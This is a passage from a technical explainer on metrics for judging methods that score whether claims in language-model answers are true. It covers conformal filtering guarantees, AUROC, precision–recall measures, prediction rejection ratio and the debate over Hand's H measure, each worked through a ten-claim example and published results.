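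Suppose nine labelled answers have cut-offs of 0.35, 0.42, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71, 0.78, 0.89 and 0.93. For a target of 80%, 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth cut-off, 0.89. Applied to Answers A and B as new answers, the method keeps only A1 and A2 from A, and nothing from B. For a target of 70%, the threshold drops to 0.78, and the method keeps five claims from Answer A, including A3, which is an error.

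The resulting guarantee is

P(every claim kept in a new answer is true) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, so that their order carries no information (statisticians call this *exchangeability*), the new answer's safe cut-off is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the nine known cut-offs. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth lowest, in which case a threshold set there removes every false claim. The guarantee holds even if the truth method is bad, but the threshold then has to be so high that it removes most of the answer.

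The number of calibration answers limits how high a target the method can guarantee. A 90% target needs at least nine answers, and a 95% target needs at least 19. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses 30 calibration questions and targets up to 95%. At 95%, the threshold's position among the ranked calibration answers is 31 × 0.95, which rounds up to 30, so the worst answer sets the threshold.

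Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves after finding many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. To score a claim, they sampled five more answers and counted how many contained it. The share of error-free answers, averaged over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test halves, closely followed the target. For biographies, about 25% of the original answers had no errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept roughly half of the claims. For competition mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by around 15 percentage points.

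The guarantee is an average over questions and calibration sets, so an individual user can get worse results. The measured share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across the splits, partly because each test half had only 25 answers. If the labels came from SAFE, the guarantee would cover only whether SAFE would support the remaining claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a weaker guarantee, in which at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims must be true. They found that relaxing the requirement gained little.

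### What the guarantee costs

A guarantee that holds on average can still fail for some subjects. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found that filtered answers were substantially less likely to be error-free when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. In the ten-claim example, answers about people like the one in Answer B might fall below the promised 80%, and answers about famous people might exceed it. The paper's method can enforce the guarantee separately for groups that the researcher names in advance. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also gives guarantees by group, while *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) rescales the scores for each prompt before applying one threshold.

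Filtering can also remove most of an answer. At a fixed target of 90%, Cherian and colleagues used Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score to filter answers to medical questions and kept an average of 24% of the claims. A learned combination of four scores raised this to 39%. The share of claims kept at a given target is therefore another easily understood way to compare truth methods.

Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary by question. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, guaranteeing a 90% chance that the answer was free of errors left almost nothing of it, but a 63% guarantee preserved nearly all of it. Their method picks a level for each question that should keep at least 70% of the claims, and tells the reader that level. Medical advice with only a 63% chance of being free of errors may still be of little use to a reader.

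In the extreme case, the method deletes every claim. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success, as Answer B did above, and a system could meet any target by returning only empty answers. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports how many answers still contain at least one claim, and what share of those answers are error-free.

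Chen and colleagues also provide the closest thing to a test of whether a threshold for filtering claims from long answers transfers from one model to another. They set a threshold using the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they removed many more true claims to do so and weren't reliably robust with other models.

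In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set as well brought that share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

Deleting claims can harm an answer even if every remaining claim is true. A proof with a missing step may be useless, and a later claim may make no sense without an earlier one. For this reason, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses the calibration data to change how the model samples its answers instead of editing the finished text.

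## What do AUROC and the other ranking metrics measure?

*Threshold-independent metrics* use the order of the truth values instead of a single cut-off, so they are also called ranking metrics. They are the most common way to test truth methods. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) lists 41 methods that measure a language model's uncertainty from its hidden states, and 33 of them have results on a ranking metric.

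### The ROC curve

Each threshold gives one confusion matrix. The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) covers every threshold at once by plotting two rates against each other:

- true positive rate, which is another name for recall;
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of unsupported claims that the method accepts.

To draw the curve for the ten-claim example, start with a threshold so high that the method accepts nothing, then lower it one claim at a time:

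| Threshold | Newly accepted claim | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | A1, supported | 1/6 | 0 |
| 0.90 | A2, supported | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.88 | A3, unsupported | 2/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.85 | A4, supported | 3/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.80 | A5, supported | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.70 | A6, supported | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | B1, unsupported | 5/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.50 | B2, supported | 6/6 | 2/4 |
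| 0.40 | B3, unsupported | 6/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | B4, unsupported | 6/6 | 4/4 |

With the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, each supported claim moves the curve up by 1/6 and each unsupported claim moves it right by 1/4. A perfect method's curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then across. Random scores give a curve that follows the diagonal on average.

AUROC is the area under this curve. The curve moves right four times, so the area consists of four strips, each 1/4 wide. Their heights are 2/6 at A3, 5/6 at B1, and 1 at both B3 and B4:

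AUROC = ¼ × (2/6 + 5/6 + 1 + 1) = 19/24 = 0.79.

The height of a strip is also the share of supported claims that score above that unsupported claim. At A3 it is 2/6 because only A1 and A2 score higher. Averaging the heights therefore gives the share of all supported–unsupported pairs that are in the right order, which is 19 of 24. The five wrong pairs are A3 above A4, A5, A6 and B2, and B1 above B2. With ties included, the general formula is

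AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (supported claims × unsupported claims).

AUROC doesn't depend on which class is positive, as long as higher scores mean that class is more likely. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC to compare 16 detectors on whole answers, with hallucinations as the positive class and high scores for likely hallucinations. Reversing both the class and the scores in the ten-claim example would leave its AUROC at 0.79, because each pair would count the same as before.

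### Ties, reversed scores and rescaling

Ties matter most when a method gives few distinct scores. Suppose the method only reports whether each of the ten claims passes the 0.5 threshold. All six supported claims pass, along with A3 and B1. The supported claims score higher than B3 and B4 in 12 pairs and tie with A3 and B1 in the other 12. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 6) / 24 = 0.75.

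This is also the balanced accuracy at that threshold. AUROC and balanced accuracy are always equal for yes-or-no scores, so AUROC adds no further information. *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that read both images and text, omits AUROC for a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

AUROC ranges from 0 to 1, although Yaldiz and colleagues describe its range as 0.5 to 1. Reversing the order of the ten claims would give an AUROC of 5/24, or about 0.21. A value far below 0.5 on a large test set usually means that someone forgot to change the sign of an uncertainty score. A value just below 0.5, such as one score's AUROC of 0.48 in *BEAR-Bench*, may only reflect chance.

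Any rescaling that keeps the order and creates no ties leaves AUROC unchanged. Halving the ten scores reduces accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.80 to 0.40, but AUROC stays at 0.79. Min-max scaling doesn't change AUROC either, and log-probabilities don't have to be converted to probabilities first.

Isotonic regression can change AUROC because it creates ties. In the ten-claim example, it gave A3 the same value as A4, A5 and A6, and gave B1 the same value as B2. Four of the five wrong pairs became ties, which raised AUROC to 21/24, or 0.88. The improvement comes from fitting the calibration to the test labels. On new claims, the merged groups could just as easily turn correctly ordered pairs into ties.

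### The precision–recall curve

The precision–recall curve also covers every threshold, but it plots precision against recall. A common summary is *average precision*, which is the mean of the precisions at each rank where a claim of the positive class appears. For the six supported claims, the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/8, so average precision is 0.86.

If unsupported claims are the positive class, the ranking starts from the lowest score instead. The precisions at B4, B3, B1 and A3 are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/8, and average precision is 0.81. Uninformative scores would get about 0.60 for supported claims and 0.40 for unsupported ones, because chance precision equals the share of claims in the positive class. The method covers 64% of the distance from chance to a perfect 1 for supported claims and 69% for unsupported claims, so relative to chance it does slightly better on unsupported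 claims, despite their lower average precision.

Researchers often report the area under this curve as AUPRC, but they can calculate it in more than one way. Joining the points with straight lines can overestimate the area, so *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses average precision. The difference is large if a method gives every claim the same score and so can't separate supported claims from unsupported ones. With unsupported claims as the positive class, average precision for the ten claims is then 0.40, the share that are unsupported. A straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to 0.40 at full recall gives an area of 0.70.

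AUPRC and AUROC can also rank methods differently. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in *BEAR-Bench*, the "max prob" score has a higher AUROC than "max entropy" (0.64 against 0.60) but a lower AUPRC (0.38 against 0.41). An AUPRC value is hard to judge without knowing the share of the positive class. In the same results, scores at chance level, with an AUROC of about 0.50, have an AUPRC below 0.30, so 0.38 is better than guessing.

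### Precision after rejecting doubtful claims

Suppose that a reader deletes the claims with the lowest truth values and keeps the rest. The *rejection–precision curve* shows how precise the remaining text is after each deletion. These are its values for the ten claims:

| Claims kept | Precision with the method's order | Precision with a perfect order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
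| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.778 | 0.887 |

The first two claims deleted, B4 and B3, are false. The third, B2, is true, so deleting it lowers precision from 0.75 to 0.71. Deleting claims at random would leave precision at 0.60 on average, however many the reader deleted.

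The *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR) compares the method's average with the other two:

PRR = (method − random) / (perfect − random) = (0.778 − 0.600) / (0.887 − 0.600) = 0.62.

The method therefore achieves 62% of the improvement that a perfect order would bring. Values can fall below 0, although Yaldiz et al. and Bakman et al. both give the range as 0 to 1. Yaldiz et al. report −0.024 for one method on mathematics problems.

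The method's unnormalised average, 0.778, is the *AUARC*, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. For claims, the accuracy of the remaining text is its precision. Some researchers plot the error rate instead and measure the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. For the ten claims, that area is 1 − 0.778 = 0.222.

Unlike AUROC, PRR also works with graded quality. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) applies PRR to programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, whose outputs can be partly right. The curve then shows the average quality of the remaining outputs.

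### One name for several calculations

PRR refers to several calculations that give different results. The usual source for the metric is *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), by Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales. In its version, an *oracle*, which always has the right answer, replaces each rejected output with a correct one instead of deleting it. This is like a reader looking up the most doubtful claims first and correcting the false ones.

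With random scores, the error rate then falls in a straight line from its starting value to zero, as *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) explains. In the ten-claim example, it starts at 0.40 and drops by 0.10 with each false claim that the reader corrects. Every true claim that the reader checks before a false one delays that correction by one step. The area under the error curve therefore depends only on the number of wrong pairs, and

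PRR with replacement = 2 × AUROC − 1.

For the ten claims, this gives 0.58 instead of 0.62. When the labels are yes or no, this version of PRR is AUROC on a different scale.

Another choice is how far to continue the rejections. *ReDAct* (2026) stops at 50% because rejecting too many outputs can artificially inflate quality. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports results for both 30% and 50%. In LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area*, part of an open-source uncertainty library, the default is 100%, but users can set a lower limit. The choice changes the result for the ten claims too:

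| Calculation | PRR |
|---|---|
| Delete claims, average over every number kept from 10 down to 1 | 0.62 |
| Delete claims, stop after five | 0.60 |
| Delete claims, stop after three | 0.70 |
| Replace rejected claims with correct ones | 0.58 |

How ties are handled can matter even more. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* keeps tied answers in the order in which they appear in the data. Under this rule, a method that gave all ten claims the same score would have a PRR of 0.62 with the claims in the table's order and −0.80 with them in reverse, even though the scores contain no information. AUROC would be 0.50 in both cases. The effect should be smaller in a large test set with no particular order, and averaging PRR over random orders of the tied claims avoids it.

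### Mistakes near the top of the ranking

When PRR is based on deleting claims, it penalises a false claim with a very high score more heavily than AUROC does. Such a claim remains until almost everything else is gone, and it makes up a large share of the few claims left. The following three orders of six supported claims (S) and four unsupported ones (U) all have 19 of 24 pairs in the right order:

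| Order, highest score first | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| S U S S S S S U U U | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| S S U S S S U S U U (the ten-claim example) | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| S S S S U U S U S U | 0.79 | 0.72 |

A reader who wants only the safest few claims would prefer the last order, because its top four are all true. The first order is better for a reader who wants to remove three false claims without losing a true one.

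The two metrics also differ on real claims. On GPT-4o-mini's biographies, four methods tested by Yaldiz and colleagues have the same AUROC of 0.671, but their PRRs range from 0.313 to 0.433. But on SALT's computed answers, Amit and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between AUROC and PRR.

### Does PRR depend on the base rate?

Bakman and colleagues use PRR as their main metric partly because they think its normalisation makes it "resilient to label imbalances". They don't test this, but we can check it on the ten claims. If we include three copies of each unsupported claim, all with the original's score, the base rate falls from 0.60 to 0.33, but the truth method is no better or worse at telling the two classes apart. Tripling the supported claims instead raises the base rate to 0.82.

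| Test set | Base rate | AUROC | Average precision, supported claims | AUARC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims tripled | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Original ten claims | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Supported claims tripled | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Normalisation removes most, but not all, of the effect of the base rate. PRR still rises by 0.08 from the top row to the bottom, while AUARC rises by 0.39. AUROC doesn't change, because tripling one class triples both the number of correctly ranked pairs and the total number of pairs. Malinin and Gales's version of PRR doesn't change either, since it depends only on AUROC. Bakman and colleagues cite Malinin and Gales for the claim about imbalance, but the claim is only approximately true of the curve Bakman and colleagues describe, which is based on the precision of the remaining samples.

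When the base rate changes in practice, the claims usually differ too, for example because the questions are harder. The scores within each class then also change, which can affect every metric in the table.

### Results on biographies

The table below gives the AUROC and PRR that Yaldiz and colleagues report for claims from the 50 biography questions, labeled by SAFE, and AUROC on TriviaQA's short answers for comparison. "Llama" is Llama-3-8B and "GPT" is GPT-4o-mini. Three methods have no GPT results because they need access to the model's internals.

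| Method | What it uses | Llama, TriviaQA AUROC | Llama, biographies AUROC | Llama, biographies PRR | GPT, biographies AUROC | GPT, biographies PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | the model's stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.698 | 0.460 | 0.717 | 0.514 |
| Eccentricity | several sampled answers | 0.809 | 0.695 | 0.415 | 0.671 | 0.421 |
| SelfDetection | answers to paraphrased questions | 0.780 | 0.687 | 0.369 | 0.671 | 0.313 |
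| CrossExamination | follow-up questions from a language model | 0.664 | 0.683 | 0.361 | 0.635 | 0.289 |
| Semantic entropy | several sampled answers | 0.799 | 0.682 | 0.403 | 0.681 | 0.447 |
| MultiLLMCollab | other language models | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.347 | 0.671 | 0.399 |
| Kernel language entropy | several sampled answers | 0.792 | 0.680 | 0.396 | 0.678 | 0.397 |
| LARS | word probabilities, with a trained scorer | 0.861 | 0.677 | 0.391 | 0.640 | 0.294 |
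| SAR | several sampled answers, weighted by relevance | 0.804 | 0.674 | 0.389 | 0.671 | 0.433 |
| P(True) | the probability of the reply "true" | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.658 | 0.372 |
| MARS | weighted word probabilities | 0.763 | 0.660 | 0.367 | 0.655 | 0.405 |
| Directional entailment graph | several sampled answers | 0.745 | 0.659 | 0.347 | 0.658 | 0.380 |
| SAPLMA | internal activations, with a trained classifier | 0.850 | 0.651 | 0.347 | – | – |
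| AttentionScore | the model's attention weights | 0.523 | 0.644 | 0.263 | – | – |
| INSIDE | internal activations for several answers | 0.711 | 0.636 | 0.221 | – | – |

Verbalized confidence has the highest AUROC and the highest PRR for both models. On Llama-3-8B's biographies, its AUROC lead over Eccentricity is 0.003, which is far too small to show which method is better without error bars, but its PRR lead is 0.045.

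The PRR values don't follow the formula 2 × AUROC − 1, which would give verbalized confidence a PRR of 0.434 for GPT-4o-mini. Yaldiz and colleagues report 0.514, which fits their description of PRR as a gain in precision from rejecting low-confidence predictions. These values therefore aren't comparable with results from the replacement version.

We would also need the base rate to turn a PRR into precision, and Yaldiz and colleagues don't report it. In a large test set with base rate *b*, a perfect ranking has an average precision over all rejection levels of *b*(1 − ln *b*). If 60% of Llama-3-8B's claims were supported, that would be 0.91, and a PRR of 0.460 would correspond to an average precision of 0.74. If 80% were supported, the two values would be 0.98 and 0.88. The same PRR would therefore mean an improvement over random deletion of 14 percentage points in the first case and 8 in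 the second.

AUROC falls the most between short answers and biographies for LARS and SAPLMA. They have the highest scores on TriviaQA, 0.861 and 0.850 for Llama-3-8B, but get only 0.677 and 0.651 on biographies. Both are trained on labelled question-and-answer data, so their performance may not carry over to claims from longer text. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on quiz answers had a similar weakness.

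Three of the 15 methods do better on Llama-3-8B's biographies than on TriviaQA. AttentionScore gains the most, rising from 0.523 on TriviaQA, which is close to guessing, to 0.644 on biographies. The gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 0.338 on TriviaQA to 0.062 on biographies.

The narrow range of results may come partly from how these methods are applied to claims. The example code from Yaldiz and colleagues uses question-and-answer generation. If they also used it for the published results, every method gave the worst possible score to the same claims, those that the model's fresh answers contradicted. If those answers contradicted, for example, 40% of unsupported claims and 12% of supported ones, a method that scored the remaining claims at random would still have an AUROC of 0.64. The narrow range could then reflect this shared step, rather than a similar ability to separate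 supported claims from unsupported ones. Noisy labels would also make the results more similar, as would any difficulty that biographies pose for every method.

### Results for newer models

Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024. Bouchard and colleagues report claim-level results for models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5. Their best scorer for each model and question set has an AUROC between 0.67 (Gemini 2.5 Pro on science and geography questions) and 0.80 (Gemini 2.5 Flash on biographies). The scorers with these two AUROCs build a graph linking each claim to the sampled answers that support it, then score the claim by its position in the graph.

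Fan and colleagues report AUROCs for six models. The table compares IUQ, their method that combines fresh answers with questions about each claim, with a simpler score that only counts how many of five sampled answers support the claim:

| Model | Biographies, sample agreement | Biographies, IUQ | LongFact, sample agreement | LongFact, IUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.732 | 0.748 | 0.705 | 0.733 |
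| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.819 | 0.847 | 0.736 | 0.749 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.875 | 0.714 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.791 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.656 | 0.689 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.733 | 0.743 |

These values are mostly higher than those in the TruthTorchLM results, but the tests differ in other ways besides the models used. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o label the claims using Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, and they chose LongFact topics that have such articles. Several methods in their comparison were also designed for long text. Older methods based on word probabilities still did poorly on the same claims. Perplexity, for instance, averaged 0.620 on biographies and 0.552 on LongFact across the five models for which it could be computed.

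AUROC depends on the claims as well as the method. Counting the samples that support each claim gets an AUROC of 0.732 on GPT-4o's biographies and 0.901 on Qwen2-VL's. Fan and colleagues also scored how well each model's separate answers agreed with its biographies, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.927 and Qwen2-VL 0.700, so Qwen2-VL contradicted itself more often. A consistency check finds errors more easily when the model doesn't repeat them, which could explain much of the difference in AUROC. A higher AUROC on a newer model's claims therefore doesn't show that the truth method has improved, unless researchers also run the older methods on those claims.

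## Which kind of metric answers which question?

The same truth method can look good on a ranking metric and bad on a threshold-dependent one. Halving every score in the ten-claim example left AUROC at 0.79 but cut accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.80 to 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores every prediction, so the drop is no reason to prefer another method, but it matters a great deal to someone whose software uses a fixed threshold of 0.5.

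A large gap in AUROC can also come with almost no gap in F1. Bouchard and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on half of the claims from Llama 4 Maverick, then measured F1 on the other half. The last row of the table is calculated from the share of claims that were correct.

| Scorer | Biographies, AUROC | Biographies, F1 | Science and geography, AUROC | Science and geography, F1 |
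|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness centrality (the claim's position in a graph of claims and sampled answers) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Entailment (how strongly the sampled answers imply the claim) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Agreement between answers to a question about the claim | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Accept every claim | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

On the science and geography questions, none of the tuned thresholds does better than accepting every claim. Someone who saw only the F1 column would think the three scorers were equally good.

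### Precision when false claims are rare

Suppose that a detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. These two rates fix one point on its ROC curve. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are really false, also depends on how many claims are false to begin with. If that share is *q*,

precision = 0.8*q* / [0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)].

For 1,000 claims, this gives:

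| False claims | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 320 | 120 | 73% | 80% | 60% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% | 80% | 95% |

The ROC curve is the same in every row because each of its rates is calculated within one class. But the share of flags that are correct falls from about three in four in the first row to one in six in the last. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change at all, and in the last row it is higher for a detector that never flags anything.

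The base rate varies this much between real test sets. In Bouchard and colleagues' test set of biographies, 35% of GPT-4o-mini's claims were incorrect, against 21% of GPT-4o's. The same detector would have a precision of 69% on the first model and 51% on the second. As language models make fewer mistakes, a smaller share of flagged claims will be incorrect, even if the detector is just as good at telling correct claims from incorrect ones.

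If a study reports the two rates, users can work out the precision for their own share of false claims. This assumes that the rates stay the same on their data, which they may not if the new questions are harder or the threshold no longer suits the scores.

### Two curves with the same area

AUROC can also hide a difference that matters at the threshold someone wants to use. Imagine two truth methods:

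- Method F gives half of the false claims lower scores than all other claims. It scores everything else at random.
- Method T gives half of the true claims higher scores than all other claims. It scores everything else at random.

Both have an AUROC of 0.75. Their ROC curves cross, as the following points show, with false claims as the positive class:

| True claims wrongly flagged | False claims caught by Method F | False claims caught by Method T |
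|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

Method F is better for an editor who can tolerate only 5% false alarms, because Method T would miss nine in ten false claims at that rate. Someone who must catch every error and can accept losing half of the true claims would do better with Method T.

Curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that researchers usually compare methods of similar quality, whose curves are unlikely to stay in the same order throughout. He cites an earlier comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best at every threshold. The 15 truth methods tested on Llama-3-8B's biographies have very similar AUROCs, so many of their curves probably cross too.

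One remedy is to measure the area under only the useful part of the curve. A simpler one is to report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. Obeso and colleagues used a 10% rate when they compared their probes with semantic entropy.

### Does AUROC use a different standard for each method?

Hand's main objection to AUROC is that it weighs the two kinds of error differently for different methods. He thinks crossing curves are a lesser problem.

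His argument starts from costs. Suppose that accepting a false claim is *c* times as bad as rejecting a true one. For any *c*, a method has a best threshold, which gives the lowest total penalty. Here are those totals for Methods F and T on 1,000 claims, 400 of them false, counting each rejected true claim as 1:

| *c* | Method F | Method T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 150 | 300 |
| 1 | 200 | 300 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 300 |
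| 3 | 600 | 300 |

Method F is better when *c* is below 1.5, and Method T is better when it is above. A researcher who doesn't know *c* could average the penalties over a range of plausible values. Hand proves that AUROC amounts to an average of this sort. If we scale the two penalties so that they add up to 1, and *b* is the base rate, then

average lowest penalty per claim = 2*b*(1 − *b*)(1 − AUROC).

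This result requires weighting each value of *c* in proportion to the number of claims that score near its best threshold, which depends on the method. Method F scores 800 claims at random, and 600 of them are true. A threshold inside that group is a best choice only when *c* is 3, so 80% of the weight falls on *c* = 3. Method T scores 700 claims at random, and 300 of them are true, so 70% of its weight falls on *c* = 0.75. The remaining weight falls on extreme values of *c* at which neither method has any loss.

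Both averages come to 0.12, but the first mostly reflects a user who strongly wants to avoid accepting false claims, and the second a user who would rather accept a false claim than lose a true one. Hand argues that how bad an error is depends on what the claims are for and can't change with the method that made it. He compares using AUROC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing only the numbers to decide who is taller.

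His alternative, the *H measure*, uses the same weights for every method. By default, it gives the most weight to cases where the penalties for the two kinds of error are about equal, and very little to cases where one is much larger. A researcher who knows which error is worse can shift the weights. The score runs from 0 for a useless method to 1 for a perfect one.

With 40% of claims false, H is 0.40 for Method F and 0.28 for Method T. With 60% false, H is 0.28 for Method F and 0.40 for Method T, although each method separates the classes as well as before. H depends on the base rate because it measures the loss from errors, which depends on how many claims of each class there are.

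Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result follows from assuming that users always find the best threshold. Many users don't know how to find it, and a threshold that is best on the calibration data may not be best on new data. They therefore consider a user who takes the score of a randomly chosen claim as the threshold, whatever the costs. If all balances between the two errors are equally likely, with the class sizes taken into account, the expected loss on a large test set is

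(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4.

This relation is the same for every method, so Hand's inconsistency disappears. It also gives AUROC a meaning for yes-or-no predictions, because balanced accuracy, averaged over all possible cut-offs, rises linearly with AUROC. In the ten-claim example, balanced accuracy averages 0.63 over the 11 cut-offs, from accepting nothing to accepting everything, and reaches 0.79 at the best one.

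Flach and colleagues also question the H measure, which they show is a variation on an older measure, the area under the cost curve. They see no need for it to depend on the base rate. Hand, who proposed the H measure, calls its default weights arbitrary.

Neither side disputes that AUROC measures ranking, and most claim-level studies use it for that purpose. Hand's objection applies when someone takes a higher AUROC as evidence that a method's mistakes will do less harm once its threshold is tuned.

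In practice, users choose thresholds neither perfectly nor at random, and a threshold set on one task can miss its target badly on another. If the penalty for each kind of error is known, it is safer to choose a threshold on calibration claims and add up the penalties on separate test claims than to infer the total from AUROC or H.

### Is the precision–recall curve better for unbalanced data?

When one class is rare, a common recommendation is to use the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) instead of AUROC. For example, the detector with 17% precision looks respectable on a ROC curve, with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, but a precision–recall curve makes it obvious that most of its flags are wrong.

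McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found that researchers often state it without a citation, or cite papers that don't argue for it. They also derive two formulas that show how the metrics differ:

- AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)
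- AUPRC = 1 − (share of claims in the negative class) × average of [FPR(*t*) / share of all claims scoring above *t*]

Both averages use the scores of the positive claims as thresholds *t*, and FPR is the false positive rate. The only difference that depends on the method is that the second formula divides by the share of claims scoring above *t*. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there counts for more.

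The effect is easy to see in the ten-claim example. A3 is false but scores just above A4, which is true. In the same way, B1 is false but scores just above B2, which is true. The table shows what happens if we swap the scores in one of these pairs, using average precision as the measure of AUPRC:

| Pair corrected | AUROC | AUPRC, supported claims positive | AUPRC, unsupported claims positive |
|---|---|---|---|
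| None | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| A3 and A4 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| B1 and B2 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Correcting either pair improves AUROC by the same amount. With supported claims as the positive class, AUPRC improves more when we correct the pair about the well-known person, because that pair is near the top of the ranking. If unsupported claims are the positive class, the ranking is reversed, so correcting the pair about the obscure person improves AUPRC more.

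McDermott and colleagues consider this a fairness problem, because AUPRC tends to favour groups in which the positive class is common. In a simulation where 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, they repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the scores. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, but choosing by AUPRC improved it in the first group and worsened it in the second. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the two groups had similar shares of positives, but choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with the higher share where the shares differed more.

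For claim-level data, the groups could be claims about famous people and claims about obscure people. A researcher who tunes a truth method by AUPRC with supported claims as the positive class may improve it mainly on famous people, for whom most claims are true. Making unsupported claims the positive class would instead favor improvements on obscure people, which may be more useful for a hallucination detector. The choice of positive class therefore matters at least as much as the amount of imbalance, which is often modest in current claim-level data. For example, between 21% and 35% of the claims in Bouchard and colleagues' biographies were incorrect.

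Their results also show how misleading it can be to compare AUPRC between models. With entailment as the scorer and supported claims as the positive class, they report:

| Model that wrote the biographies | Claims correct | AUROC | AUPRC | Share of the distance from chance to perfect AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 57% |

AUPRC is higher for GPT-4o only because more of its claims are true. The last column adjusts for this and gives the same order as AUROC.

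McDermott and colleagues still consider AUPRC suitable when false positives do serious harm, the highest-scored items matter most, and equal treatment of different groups isn't needed. This roughly describes a fact-checker who has time to investigate only the 20 most suspicious claims, with unsupported claims as the positive class. Even then, precision among those 20 would be a more direct measure. For comparing methods with no particular use in mind, McDermott and colleagues recommend a metric that weights every correction equally, as AUROC does.

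### Does a score of 0.8 mean 80%?

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether 80% of claims with a score of 0.8 are true. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 don't measure this either, because they depend only on whether each score falls above or below the threshold. If we replaced every score of 0.5 or more in the ten-claim example with 0.51 and every lower score with 0.49, those four metrics would stay the same at a threshold of 0.5, although the scores would no longer resemble the probability that a claim is true.

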